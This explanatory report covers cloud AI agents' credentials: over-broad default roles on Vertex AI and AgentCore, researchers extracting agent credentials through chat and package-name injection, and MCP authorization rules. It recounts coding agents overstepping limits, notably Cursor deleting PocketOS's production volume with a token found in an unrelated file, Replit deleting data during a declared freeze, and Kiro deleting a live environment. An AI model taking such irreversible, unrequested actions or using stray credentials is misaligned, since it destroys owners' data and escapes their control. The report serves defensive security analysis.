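A program that reads a file from cloud storage has to prove that it is allowed to. If a developer puts a key in the program's code, every copy of the code contains the key, which may work until someone replaces it. Cloud platforms let the developer attach an identity to the program instead, so the developer never handles a key. Google calls this identity a service account, and Amazon's AWS calls it a role. While the program runs, it gets credentials for that identity from the platform's metadata service, and these expire within hours.

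Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* explains that on AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, all code running inside a resource takes on the attached role's identity. That includes an agent's tools and any code its model writes there. AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which separates it from other agents' files and processes, but the role's credentials also work outside that machine for anything the role permits.

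Writing a narrow role takes effort, so platforms offer to create roles for their users. AgentCore's starter toolkit, a program for deploying agents, can create the role automatically, and AWS advertises "Instant Setup" as a benefit of this option. The default role has to suit agents that AWS knows nothing about, and it also covers the platform's own tasks, such as fetching the agent's code and writing logs.

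Google's equivalent is called a "service agent", which is an account that Google manages, not an AI agent. The security company XM Cyber says these accounts often get broad permissions across a customer's whole project because Google's services need them to function.

### Vertex AI: the customer's files and Google's

Vertex AI is Google's platform for building and running AI systems. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the default account for agents deployed there. The researchers built an agent with a tool that revealed the account's credentials, then tried those credentials elsewhere. This showed what an attacker could gain from a malicious or compromised agent, but the researchers did not test whether a stranger could take over a well-built one.

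The account could list and read every Google Cloud Storage file in the customer's project. A company that deployed an agent to answer questions about holiday policy would also have given it access to any contracts or backups stored there.

The account also had access to parts of Google's own systems. The researchers used its credentials to download private container images (packaged programs) for the Vertex AI service and to see the names of other restricted images. In a separate project that Google maintained for the deployed agent, they found setup files that mentioned internal storage areas. They tried to open one of these areas but could not.

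Unit 42 confirmed that ordinary customer accounts could not open the private image repositories. The boundary between customer and provider failed because the default account had permissions on both sides. The service probably needed Google's images to set up the agent, but the agent did not need to read them while answering questions. Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevent the account from changing production images, so an attacker could not have used it to plant code in images that other customers run.

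The credentials also had OAuth scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive that customers could not edit. The scopes alone did not expose anyone's email, because the account also needed a separate permission that Google does not grant by default. Unit 42 called them a latent risk. For instance, if an administrator later gave the account too much access to Drive, the scopes would not restrict that access.

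### Google's response and customer-supplied accounts

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. However, Unit 42 reports no reduction in the default account's permissions.

Google's main advice to customers was to "Bring Your Own Service Account". The customer creates an account, grants it only the permissions the agent needs, and attaches it in place of the default. An agent that needs one folder can then have an account that reads only that folder, so an attacker who steals the account's credentials cannot read the project's other files.

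Customers should create a separate account for each agent, or at least for each kind of job, because a shared account needs the permissions of every agent that uses it.

XM Cyber found two other ways to misuse Google's service agents, one in the same part of Vertex AI. Someone with minimal permissions in a project could take over a much more powerful account. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

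### AgentCore: an unchecked package name

On AgentCore, an agent can run code in a sandbox called Code Interpreter. AWS's software kit for Python includes a helper that installs extra packages there. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws in this helper. BeyondTrust, which sells access management software, published them on September 28. The helper inserted a package name into a command without checking it properly, so a crafted name could make the sandbox run other commands. This is the same kind of mistake as the SQL injection in Anthropic's SQLite server.

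An attacker could get AWS credentials this way only under three conditions:

- text that the attacker could influence reached the helper
- the customer used a vulnerable version of the kit
- the customer had attached a role to the sandbox

The text could come from a user, a document the agent processed, or a list of required packages in a stranger's code repository. BeyondTrust said the sandbox's isolation held throughout. The damage would have come from the role, whose credentials could give access to other AWS services if its permissions were too broad. The attacker's activity could look like the application's own in AWS's logs.

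AWS needed two attempts to fix the problem. *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) reports that version 1.6.1, released in April, replaced a list of forbidden characters with a pattern that names had to match. BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia found a way past the pattern. Version 1.18.1, released in July, tightened it and made the system treat each name as plain text, much as a parameterized query treats its inputs.

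For customers who could not update, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) recommended a fixed list of approved packages. For the second flaw, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) told them not to pass "untrusted or model-generated input" to the helper. AWS was right to include model output, since a model may repeat a name it read in a stranger's file. But this advice also limits an agent that is supposed to choose its own packages.

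BeyondTrust's earlier post, *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, explains that customers can also leave the role out for Code Interpreter and AgentCore's browser. A sandbox that only draws charts from data already in the conversation may not need AWS access, and without a role it has no AWS credentials to steal. An agent itself must have a role, so customers can only narrow that role's permissions.

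The same post describes another way to reach an agent's role. AgentCore has a permission that lets its holder run commands inside an agent's virtual machine and read the role's credentials there. These commands don't pass through the model, so its safeguards do not apply. An employee with few permissions could gain all of the agent's. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission, but AWS recommends giving the permission only to people who need to run commands directly.

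### One default role for every agent

BeyondTrust's package flaws mattered most when a customer had attached a role with broad permissions. In a report that SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates to April 8, 2026, Unit 42 found that AWS's starter toolkit created such roles automatically. When a developer deployed an agent, the toolkit also set up a memory store, an image repository and a role whose permissions used wildcards, which match every resource of a given type. According to Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, these permissions gave access to images, memory, code interpreters and other agents across the customer's account.

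Some of these permissions were more dangerous in combination. An agent needed an identifier to open another agent's memory, but Unit 42 found one in an image that the role could download. Code interpreters run under their own roles, so an agent that could use all of them could also use an interpreter as a confused deputy, acting with permissions that the agent's own role lacked.

In October 2026 the security company Zenity published a similar finding about AgentCore's default role. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers got a test agent to reveal its credentials through an ordinary chat. The credentials worked outside AgentCore and gave access to all AgentCore agents in the same account and region. The researchers could read users' private conversations, fetch stored keys for other services, and change other agents' long-term memory. The memory changes would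 remain after the stolen credentials expired.

Zenity had reported the access to credentials on December 25, 2025, and the role's excessive permissions on January 12. In February, AWS switched AgentCore to a stricter version of the metadata service, which made the credentials harder to obtain. The role was unchanged when Zenity checked on June 22, but by September 29 AWS had narrowed it considerably. The role no longer let an agent start other agents, read private conversations or use AWS's secrets store.

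### A read-only reporting agent

Suppose a company wants an agent on AgentCore that reads one sales file each morning and writes a summary for a manager. The agent keeps no memory between runs and uses no outside services. The table compares the agent's needs with the default permissions that AWS's documentation, Unit 42 and Zenity described before AWS narrowed the role.

| Resource | Default permissions | What the reporting agent needs |
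|---|---|---|
| Container images | Download any image in the account | Download its own image |
| Logs | List all log groups in the region and write logs | Write its own logs |
| Language models | Call models through AWS | Call one model |
| Agents' memory | Read and change any agent's memory | None |
| Other agents | Start any agent | None |
| Code interpreters | Use any interpreter | None |
| Stored keys | Fetch keys for connected services | None |
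| Sales file | None listed | Read one file |

Four of the default permissions are useless to this agent, and three are wider than necessary. The agent's role also allows it to change other agents' memory and start agents that can write, even if its instructions limit it to reading.

The permissions the researchers listed don't include reading the sales file, so the developer would probably have to add that one. That would be a good time to review the role, but a developer in a hurry could add the permission and leave the rest unchanged. On Vertex AI, the default account could already read every file in the project, including the sales file, so the agent would work on the first try and the developer might never look at its permissions.

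The excess grows with the number of agents, like the routes between systems on a shared bridge. Ten agents with default roles of this kind have 90 routes into one another's memory. If each role covers only its own agent's memory, there are none, even though the virtual machines are equally well isolated in both cases.

### Who is responsible for a default

AWS and Google say that customers must set suitable permissions. AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. It described the behavior in Zenity's report as "expected and documented". A reasonable argument for this position is that a provider cannot know which sales file an agent will need. An overly narrow default also makes new agents fail, and a frustrated developer may respond by granting far too much access.

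Critics argue that warning developers about the default role does not make it safe. AppSec Labs objected that AWS had responded to Unit 42 by clarifying its documentation, while the toolkit still created roles with wildcard permissions. Developers who want a working agent in a few minutes are unlikely to read about permissions first, and a successful test can become a production system with the default role still in place.

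The critics have the better argument about access between agents. The toolkit created each agent's memory store and image repository along with its role, so it could have limited the role to those resources without any information about the customer's business. AWS's later changes also suggest that a narrower default was practical. AWS's argument is stronger for business data, where only the customer can say which files an agent should read.

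Google's customers could replace the default account, but only Google could edit its OAuth scopes or remove its access to Google's private images.

Most customers may well keep the defaults, since changing them takes extra work, but neither the Vertex AI report nor the AgentCore report measured how many run them in production. Unit 42 showed what the toolkit created but did not count how many companies kept the role.

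AWS handled the package flaws differently from the role's broad permissions. It gave each flaw a public identifier, named the affected versions and released a fix. Zenity's first report, about access to credentials, ended with the status "informative". A customer who followed security notices would therefore have learned to update the Python kit but might not have known to check the role, which determined how much damage the flaws could do.

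In December 2026 AWS previewed a separate identity for each agent, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). This could make it easier to see and limit what each agent may do. Customers who used the starter toolkit earlier should still inspect the roles it created, because a narrower default for new agents may not change existing ones.

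## Deletions with no attacker: PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro

Researchers worried that an attacker might take over an agent and use the default roles on AgentCore and Vertex AI. An agent can also misuse a broad credential by mistake while working for its owner. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, using a token meant for managing web addresses. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services went down after an action by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Neither incident involved an attacker, so better protection against prompt injection would not have prevented them.

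### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on a volume, or cloud disk, at the hosting provider Railway. The company had a production environment that served customers and a staging environment for testing changes.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. Without being asked, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request to Railway's API then deleted the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine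 seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains for its services. Crane wrote that Railway had not warned PocketOS that the token could also delete production volumes, and that the company would never have stored the token had it known.

Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself and documented that wiping the volume would delete them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

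Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of the incident for Railway, says the company eventually recovered everything. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all its customers, whether or not they set up their own. It also found that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Copies therefore still existed while Crane was rebuilding bookings by hand, but he had no way to know that.

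### The agent's explanation and the rules it broke

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had neither read Railway's documentation nor checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running irreversible commands that the user had not requested.

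Crane called this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be cautious, because part of the story came from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation afterward, from the record of the conversation. It may describe the agent's steps accurately, and a developer can check those against the logs, but it is weak evidence of why the agent took them. Railway confirmed the facts that matter most here: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token covered the whole account, and the API deleted a production volume immediately.

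The rules the agent broke were instructions to the model. Crane wrote that Cursor also advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment. He concluded that a vendor's instructions to its model "are advisory, not enforcing". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented by the time Railway restored the database.

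An earlier case supports Crane's conclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

### Could a narrower token have prevented it?

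Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He also conceded that Railway had not made the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

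| Credential | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all workspaces | Yes, and the agent used one of these |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the workspace included production |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Probably, unless PocketOS had limited it to staging |
| OAuth | What a user has allowed an outside application to do | Only if the user had allowed it |

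Railway was right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have protected the database. Crane needed a token limited to certain actions, and the first three kinds only limit where a token works. If the custom domains belonged to the production environment, as customers' web addresses usually do, a token for managing them would have had to work in production and could probably have deleted the volume there too. OAuth offered finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, not for a developer's own scripts.

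Other customers raised the same concern on Railway's forum, in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. One called the scope of these tokens "pretty dangerous". Another thought customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in "a random file", but also wanted scoped keys. Keeping the token out of the file would have prevented the deletion. If the token had allowed only what PocketOS thought it did, leaving it in the file would still have been much less risky, because an agent that misused it could have broken only some web addresses.

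### What Railway changed

Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion for 48 hours. The API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that it now delays API deletions by 48 hours too, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" cannot destroy data with one request. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

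Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead of the API. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access. The server issues short-lived tokens, so no token has to be stored in a file, and it offers only a fixed set of tools. Crane had warned other customers against this server because he believed it relied on the same unscoped permissions, but his own agent had called the API directly instead of using the server.

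Railway's server is a clear improvement over a permanent account-wide token, but Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that its fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one that can run commands on a developer's machine can bypass the MCP server with any token it finds there, as this one did. A company that moves its agents to a bridge service should find and revoke the tokens they used before.

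### Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that errors involving Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud unit, AWS. In the more serious one, in mid-December, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. A Reuters summary of the report, carried by The Standard, said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

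In the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers in these two cases did not need a second person's approval for such changes, as they normally would have.

In a reply published the next day, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the event as extremely limited. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon had told the Financial Times that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer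 had "broader permissions than expected".

The two sides also disagreed about the second incident. Amazon first told the newspaper that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong in an internal system. They give little detail about the incident, so the December interruption is the better documented case.

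### Was it user error?

Amazon is right about the permissions. If Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, the engineer or an ordinary script running under that account could also have deleted the environment, and correct permissions would have stopped all three.

However, a company may give an engineer broad permissions because it trusts that person to know when not to use them. An agent that inherits those permissions has not earned that trust. The decision to treat AI tools as extensions of their operators was therefore part of the cause, and that decision was specific to AI tools. One engineer probably did not set that policy, so "user error" is a poor name for it.

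After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, which also suggests that a misconfigured role was not the only problem. Even when the permissions are right, a reviewer can ask whether deleting a live environment is a sensible way to fix it.

It also matters whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, the case is close to an ordinary human mistake made on bad advice. If Kiro did not ask, it chose an irreversible step and carried it out alone.

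According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Testing that claim would require the number of mistakes per change for people and for agents, which cannot be calculated from a handful of incidents. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. Citing the Financial Times, Fortune wrote that internal documents had linked the problems to Amazon's AI initiatives before someone deleted that passage. These incidents make "coincidence" harder to accept, although they do not show that AI tools err more often than people.

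### What the agents changed

A person with the same permissions could have caused either incident, but would probably have been less likely to do so.

A person can also send a deletion request in an instant, but someone who first had to search unrelated files for a token would have had several minutes to wonder whether deleting a volume was a good idea. The agent went through those steps too quickly for anyone watching to be expected to intervene.

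Many developers would also have hesitated to use a token they found in an unrelated file, or would have asked a colleague what it was for. Newer models may be more restrained. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model is less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running code. But even an agent that seldom oversteps its limits could do serious damage over thousands of tasks. Such restraint was not a factor in the Kiro case, because the engineer's permissions were already sufficient.

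The agents also failed to pause before an action they could not undo. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a reasonable way to repair a test system that holds nothing of value, but in production it causes an outage and may destroy data. Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, often don't know the difference between staging and production when the API treats them alike. He adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse.

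People also confuse the two environments. In a case Fortune (2026) described, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to remove. The agent deleted the live system, including a database with years of course data, and Grigorev needed help from AWS support to get it back. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. The setup mistake led to the database's deletion because nobody reviewed the list of things to delete.

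### Separate credentials for destructive actions

The credential an agent uses every day should not allow it to delete production data. An operator can give the agent a token for creating and changing things, and keep the permission to delete in a separate credential. If the agent decides it needs to delete something, it must then ask a person who holds that credential. This is coarser than setting permissions for each task, but it takes much less work, because the operator only has to identify the few actions that would be hard to reverse.

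The second credential has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. PocketOS's token was nominally separate from the agent's task, but it was on the same machine. An agent that can read every file on a machine effectively has every token stored in them. The operator can keep the second credential on another machine or in a password manager that requires a person to unlock it.

A confirmation step can serve the same purpose if an agent cannot complete it. Many services ask users to type the name of whatever they are about to delete, which makes a person stop and read, but an agent can supply the name. Crane therefore called for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message or an email. Email works only if the agent has no access to the mailbox. ServiceNow's supervised mode had a similar weakness when it asked for approval in a conversation that the attacker controlled.

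"Destructive" needs a broad definition, because a token that cannot delete a volume may still be able to overwrite it, and a database login that cannot drop a table may still be able to empty it row by row. But agents that test software create and remove temporary systems all day, and a person asked to approve each one would soon approve requests without reading them. A practical compromise is to let agents delete freely in staging and require the second credential in production. This works only if the two environments share no volumes and the agent's staging token does not work in production.

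### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service accepts a request to delete something but waits before erasing it. In a post written before the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab described how Railway does this. Railway sets a deletion time, marks the volume as scheduled for deletion, and erases it at that time unless someone cancels. It also emails the owner a link to restore the volume.

The delay works regardless of who sent the request or why, so it protects equally against a confused agent, a faulty script and a tired engineer. Crane noticed the loss at PocketOS within minutes, so a delay would have reduced the incident to a short interruption. But the delay has to apply to every way of deleting the data. Railway had already built this safeguard, but the agent used the one interface that lacked it.

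A 48-hour delay can be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, Railway erases it at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most office workers are back at their desks. By then everyone would notice that a live booking system was missing, but perhaps not an archive that someone opens once a month. The warning email helps only if it reaches a person, so it should not go solely to a mailbox that an agent manages. The credential that can request a deletion also should not be able to shorten the delay, or an agent trying to free up space might do both.

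The delay can also be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway user meirelon reported failed deletions after seeing that the volumes were still listed. The user had kept repeating the commands, although the deletions were already scheduled. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the data, so the service should reply that the deletion is scheduled and give the time it will happen.

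Delayed deletion protects stored data but does not necessarily keep a service running. In the Kiro case, customers lost access to Cost Explorer for hours, and Amazon did not report any lost data. A delay would have helped them only if the old environment had kept working during it. Delayed deletion also does not protect against changes inside a database. If an agent empties a table, the volume still exists, so the delay never starts.

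### Backups outside the token's reach

Backups protect against these changes too, as long as the same mistake cannot destroy them. Railway's volume backups could restore a database after a bad update, but a single request could delete both the database and its backups. Crane argued that such copies should not be called backups. They help with small errors, but a company also needs at least one copy that no credential on its developers' machines can delete.

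That copy can be with another provider or in a separate account that the everyday tokens do not cover. The backup program needs only permission to read the database and add new copies. If it could also change or delete old copies, an agent that found its credential could erase the whole history. One customer on Railway's forum added an extra backup of this general kind after reading Crane's post.

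How much data a company loses depends on the age of its newest surviving copy. With a daily backup elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings, instead of the three months it was missing until Railway recovered the rest. It could also have started restoring the database on Friday evening without waiting for Railway. Railway eventually recovered the data from its disaster backups, which it kept to protect against hardware failures and natural disasters. PocketOS had no control over those backups and no promise of how quickly Railway could restore data from them. Crane asked providers to publish such commitments.

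Companies also need to practice restoring their backups, since an untested copy may be incomplete. Newer models have not removed this need. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season of television, so the show could not air.

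## The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules and their critics

The token that the agent found at PocketOS was genuine and allowed deletion, so Railway accepted it. MCP's authorization rules, which cover servers that agents reach over the internet, would not have blocked such a token either. The rules determine which tokens a server may accept. They recommend tokens with narrow permissions, but server operators decide how narrow.

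### Five versions of the rules

MCP's first version, from November 2024, did not require a login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect models to programs on the user's own machine. If a developer put a server without a login on the internet, anyone who found it could use its tools.

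The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to the protocol's changelog. This gave remote servers a standard way to block unauthorized access. It also protected the one-time code that the authorization server sends through the browser when a user approves a client. To trade that code for a token, the client now had to supply a secret it had created before the login, so someone who intercepted the code could not use it.

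In June 2025, MCP servers became "resource servers", which check tokens that an authorization server issues. Clients also had to state which MCP server they wanted a token for. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025), this requirement is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A client learns from the MCP server which authorization server to use, so a malicious MCP server could name one that also issues tokens for other services. The client might then send the malicious server a token that works on those services. If the token names the malicious server as its audience, every other server that checks the audience will reject it.

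The November 2025 version changed how clients identify themselves. Many authorization servers let any client register automatically, which is convenient when thousands of clients and servers have no prior relationship. But an attacker could also register a client with a return address they controlled, and a user who approved it would unknowingly send them the login code. The new method, Client ID Metadata Documents, identifies a client by the web address of a document that lists its name and permitted return addresses. Only someone who controls that web address can change the document. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for the method, an operator can use the address's domain to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar client.

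The document cannot show which program on the user's computer will receive the authorization code, so a local impostor can still point to a genuine client's document. Authorization servers must therefore display where the code will go, and users have to notice if the destination looks wrong.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the July 28, 2026 version, which addresses "mix-up" attacks. In these attacks, a malicious authorization server gets a client to send it a login code that a legitimate server issued. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that this is more of a problem in MCP because one client connects to many servers and often discovers their authorization servers as it runs. The client must now record which authorization server should respond and reject any response that names a different one.

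This check has a gap because authorization servers are only encouraged to include their names in their responses. If an honest server omits its name, the client may proceed without the protection. A future version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the name mandatory.

The same version removed sessions, mainly so that operators could run MCP servers on ordinary web infrastructure, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, now gives the agent an identifier called a handle, which the agent sends back as a tool argument. Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers to treat a handle as proof of identity, because anyone who obtained or guessed one could then open another user's cart.

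Servers must also mark some results as public or private to indicate which ones shared caches may store. This could help prevent mix-ups between tenants. However, the requirement covers lists and stored resources, not the results of tool calls, through which an agent would usually receive another company's tasks or tickets in such a mix-up.

### A calendar token at a database server

In a hypothetical example, a company's authorization server issues tokens for two MCP servers, one for calendars and one for a customer database. An employee's agent gets a token to read the employee's calendar. The calendar server logs incoming tokens, and an intruder copies the agent's token from the log and presents it to the database server.

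| What the database server checks | Result for the calendar token |
|---|---|
| Signature | Passes, because the company's authorization server issued it |
| Expiry | Passes until the token expires |
| Scope | Passes if both servers use a scope called "read" |
| Audience | Fails, because the token names the calendar server |

If the database server doesn't check the stolen token's audience, it treats the intruder as the employee and returns customer records. The check makes the server refuse the request, though the intruder can still read the employee's calendar until the token expires.

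The check has been mandatory since June 2025, but it takes some work to set up because most authorization servers do not put an MCP server's address in the audience field by default, according to Zuplo, which sells software for managing access to online services. If an operator can't change this, Zuplo suggests configuring the MCP server to accept the identifier that the authorization server supplies. That works if each MCP server has its own identifier. If the calendar and database servers accept the same one, a token for either will pass the check at both.

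A strict check can also reject legitimate requests. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists mismatched audiences among the faults that developers reported, and describes one project where a mismatch in a token's contents stopped the server from handling requests. A developer whose login page works but whose server doesn't may be tempted to turn the check off. The server would then appear to work, but it would also accept tokens meant for other servers.

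### Why a server may not pass a token on

Suppose the calendar server needs a customer's phone number for a meeting. The easiest way would be to forward the employee's calendar token to the database server. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough. Forwarding the token works only if the database server doesn't check the token's audience or checks it too loosely.

Confused logs and the wider damage from a stolen token are two reasons for the ban. Model Context Protocol gives several others:

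- The downstream system may assume that the MCP server has already checked the token.
- If clients hold tokens that work downstream, they can go around the MCP server's request limits and monitoring.
- The MCP server may be unable to read a token meant for another service, so it cannot tell its clients apart.
- A server that only relays requests today may need its own security controls later, which are easier to add if it already uses separate tokens.

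Developers do break the rule against passing tokens through. *ADR-005*, a design record for the Nextcloud MCP server, which connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, acknowledges that the server's default mode did so. The maintainers planned to remove every code path that did this and use token exchange instead.

The ban also makes it harder to tell the downstream system who the user is, because forwarding the user's token is the simplest way to do that. A developer who cannot easily get a separate downstream token for each user may use one broad key for everyone instead. But 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail used a second OAuth login to get access to another service on the user's behalf.

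### Asking for more permission only when needed

The November 2025 version also added step-by-step consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). An agent can start with a token for low-risk actions, such as listing tools and reading. If it tries to write a file, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client asks the authorization server for a new token, usually with the user's approval, and tries again. An intruder who steals the first token cannot use it to write anything.

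The first request can still be too broad. If the server does not name the scopes it needs, the client asks for every scope the server publishes. The reason given in the Model Context Protocol's guidance is that a general-purpose client does not know which scopes it needs, while the authorization server and the user can decide during approval. That is a lot to ask of a user who may be seeing the scope names for the first time on the approval screen. The server's developer is in a better position to choose, and the same guidance lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake.

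Permissions also accumulate. When a client needs more access, it asks for its earlier scopes together with the new ones. If S is the set it has already requested and R is the set the server now requires, the new request is:

S ∪ R

An agent that reads files in the morning, writes one at noon and deletes a database record in the afternoon may end the day with a token that allows all three. Each permission was needed when it was added, and keeping the earlier ones means the client doesn't lose permissions it still needs and have to request them again. But the rules include no step for giving up a scope when a task is finished.

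Servers can also request more access than a task needs. The guidance recommends that they request related scopes that "commonly work together", to save users from repeated prompts, and allows them to include any scope they expect the client to need soon. A user who approves writing files may therefore also approve deleting them.

Even a careful developer may have no single narrowest scope to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines 517 Google programming interfaces, whose documentation lists the scopes that permit each operation. Any one of them is enough, and the developer chooses which to request. For example, one scope might cover reading all of a user's files, while another covers reading and changing only the files that an app created. Each allows something that the other does not, so the better choice depends on which files the task involves and how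 sensitive the others are.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

People's decisions can cause the same accumulation over months. OWASP's *MCP02:2025* calls it "scope creep" when someone widens a temporary or narrow permission, for convenience or by accident, until an agent has broad or even administrative access. The entry belongs to OWASP's *MCP Top 10* list of risks, which is still in beta.

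Microsoft's *MCP02* illustrates scope creep with the story of an MCP server that checks code quality. At first the server can only read repositories. Six months later, a developer gives it write access so that it can update documentation files. A year after that, the company drops the feature but leaves the permission in place. An attacker who steals a developer's credentials can then use the server to change production code.

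Each request in this case was reasonable, but nobody was responsible for revoking the permission. OWASP recommends setting an expiry date on permissions, reviewing them regularly and sending an alert whenever they increase. Expiry would have helped most here. If the write access had lapsed every three months, someone would have had to request it again, and nobody would have done so after the feature was gone.

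OWASP also recommends giving each agent its own identity and having different people grant permissions and deploy code. It lists warning signs that a company can look for without knowing anything about MCP, such as accounts that several teams share and permission changes that leave no record.

### What a correct token leaves open

Suppose the employee's agent now gets a token with the database server as its audience and "read" as its scope. If that scope covers every table, the agent can read salaries while looking up a customer's phone number. The audience doesn't prevent this because it identifies only the server and doesn't limit the token to a particular table or task. GitHub's server had the same problem when one valid token covered both public and private repositories.

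Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, developers should not treat a token's scopes as sufficient authorization by themselves. A database server, for example, should also check whether the employee making a request may see the requested record. But the server can check this only against the staff information its developer has provided, and many bridge services leave that access decision to the downstream system.

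The MCP specification does not cover how a server logs in to the system it connects to, as Stack Overflow (2026) points out, so even a server that checks every incoming token may run each query as an administrator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that MCP has no ready way to revoke permissions across a chain of agents. If an employee's agent has already passed work to another agent, canceling the employee's token may not stop that work.

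### The NSA's criticisms

In May 2026 the NSA warned that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed. It compared MCP to early web protocols, which also left many security decisions to developers. MCP's July version resolved few of the agency's complaints.

The NSA objected that MCP components can process data without access control and that many have no authentication. Authorization is still optional in the protocol. The agency advises companies to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers that lack a login or that nobody approved. Scans are useful even in a company with strict rules, because a developer can start a test server in minutes and forget about it.

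It also criticized MCP for having no way to exchange roles when a client and server connect, for example to establish that a user may read records but not delete them. The July version adds no such exchange, and it removes the opening handshake that could have included one. Scopes can set some of these limits, but each server defines its own, so "read" may cover one folder on one server and a whole database on another. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. A company could then keep a public weather tool separate from one that reads health records, whatever their scopes are called.

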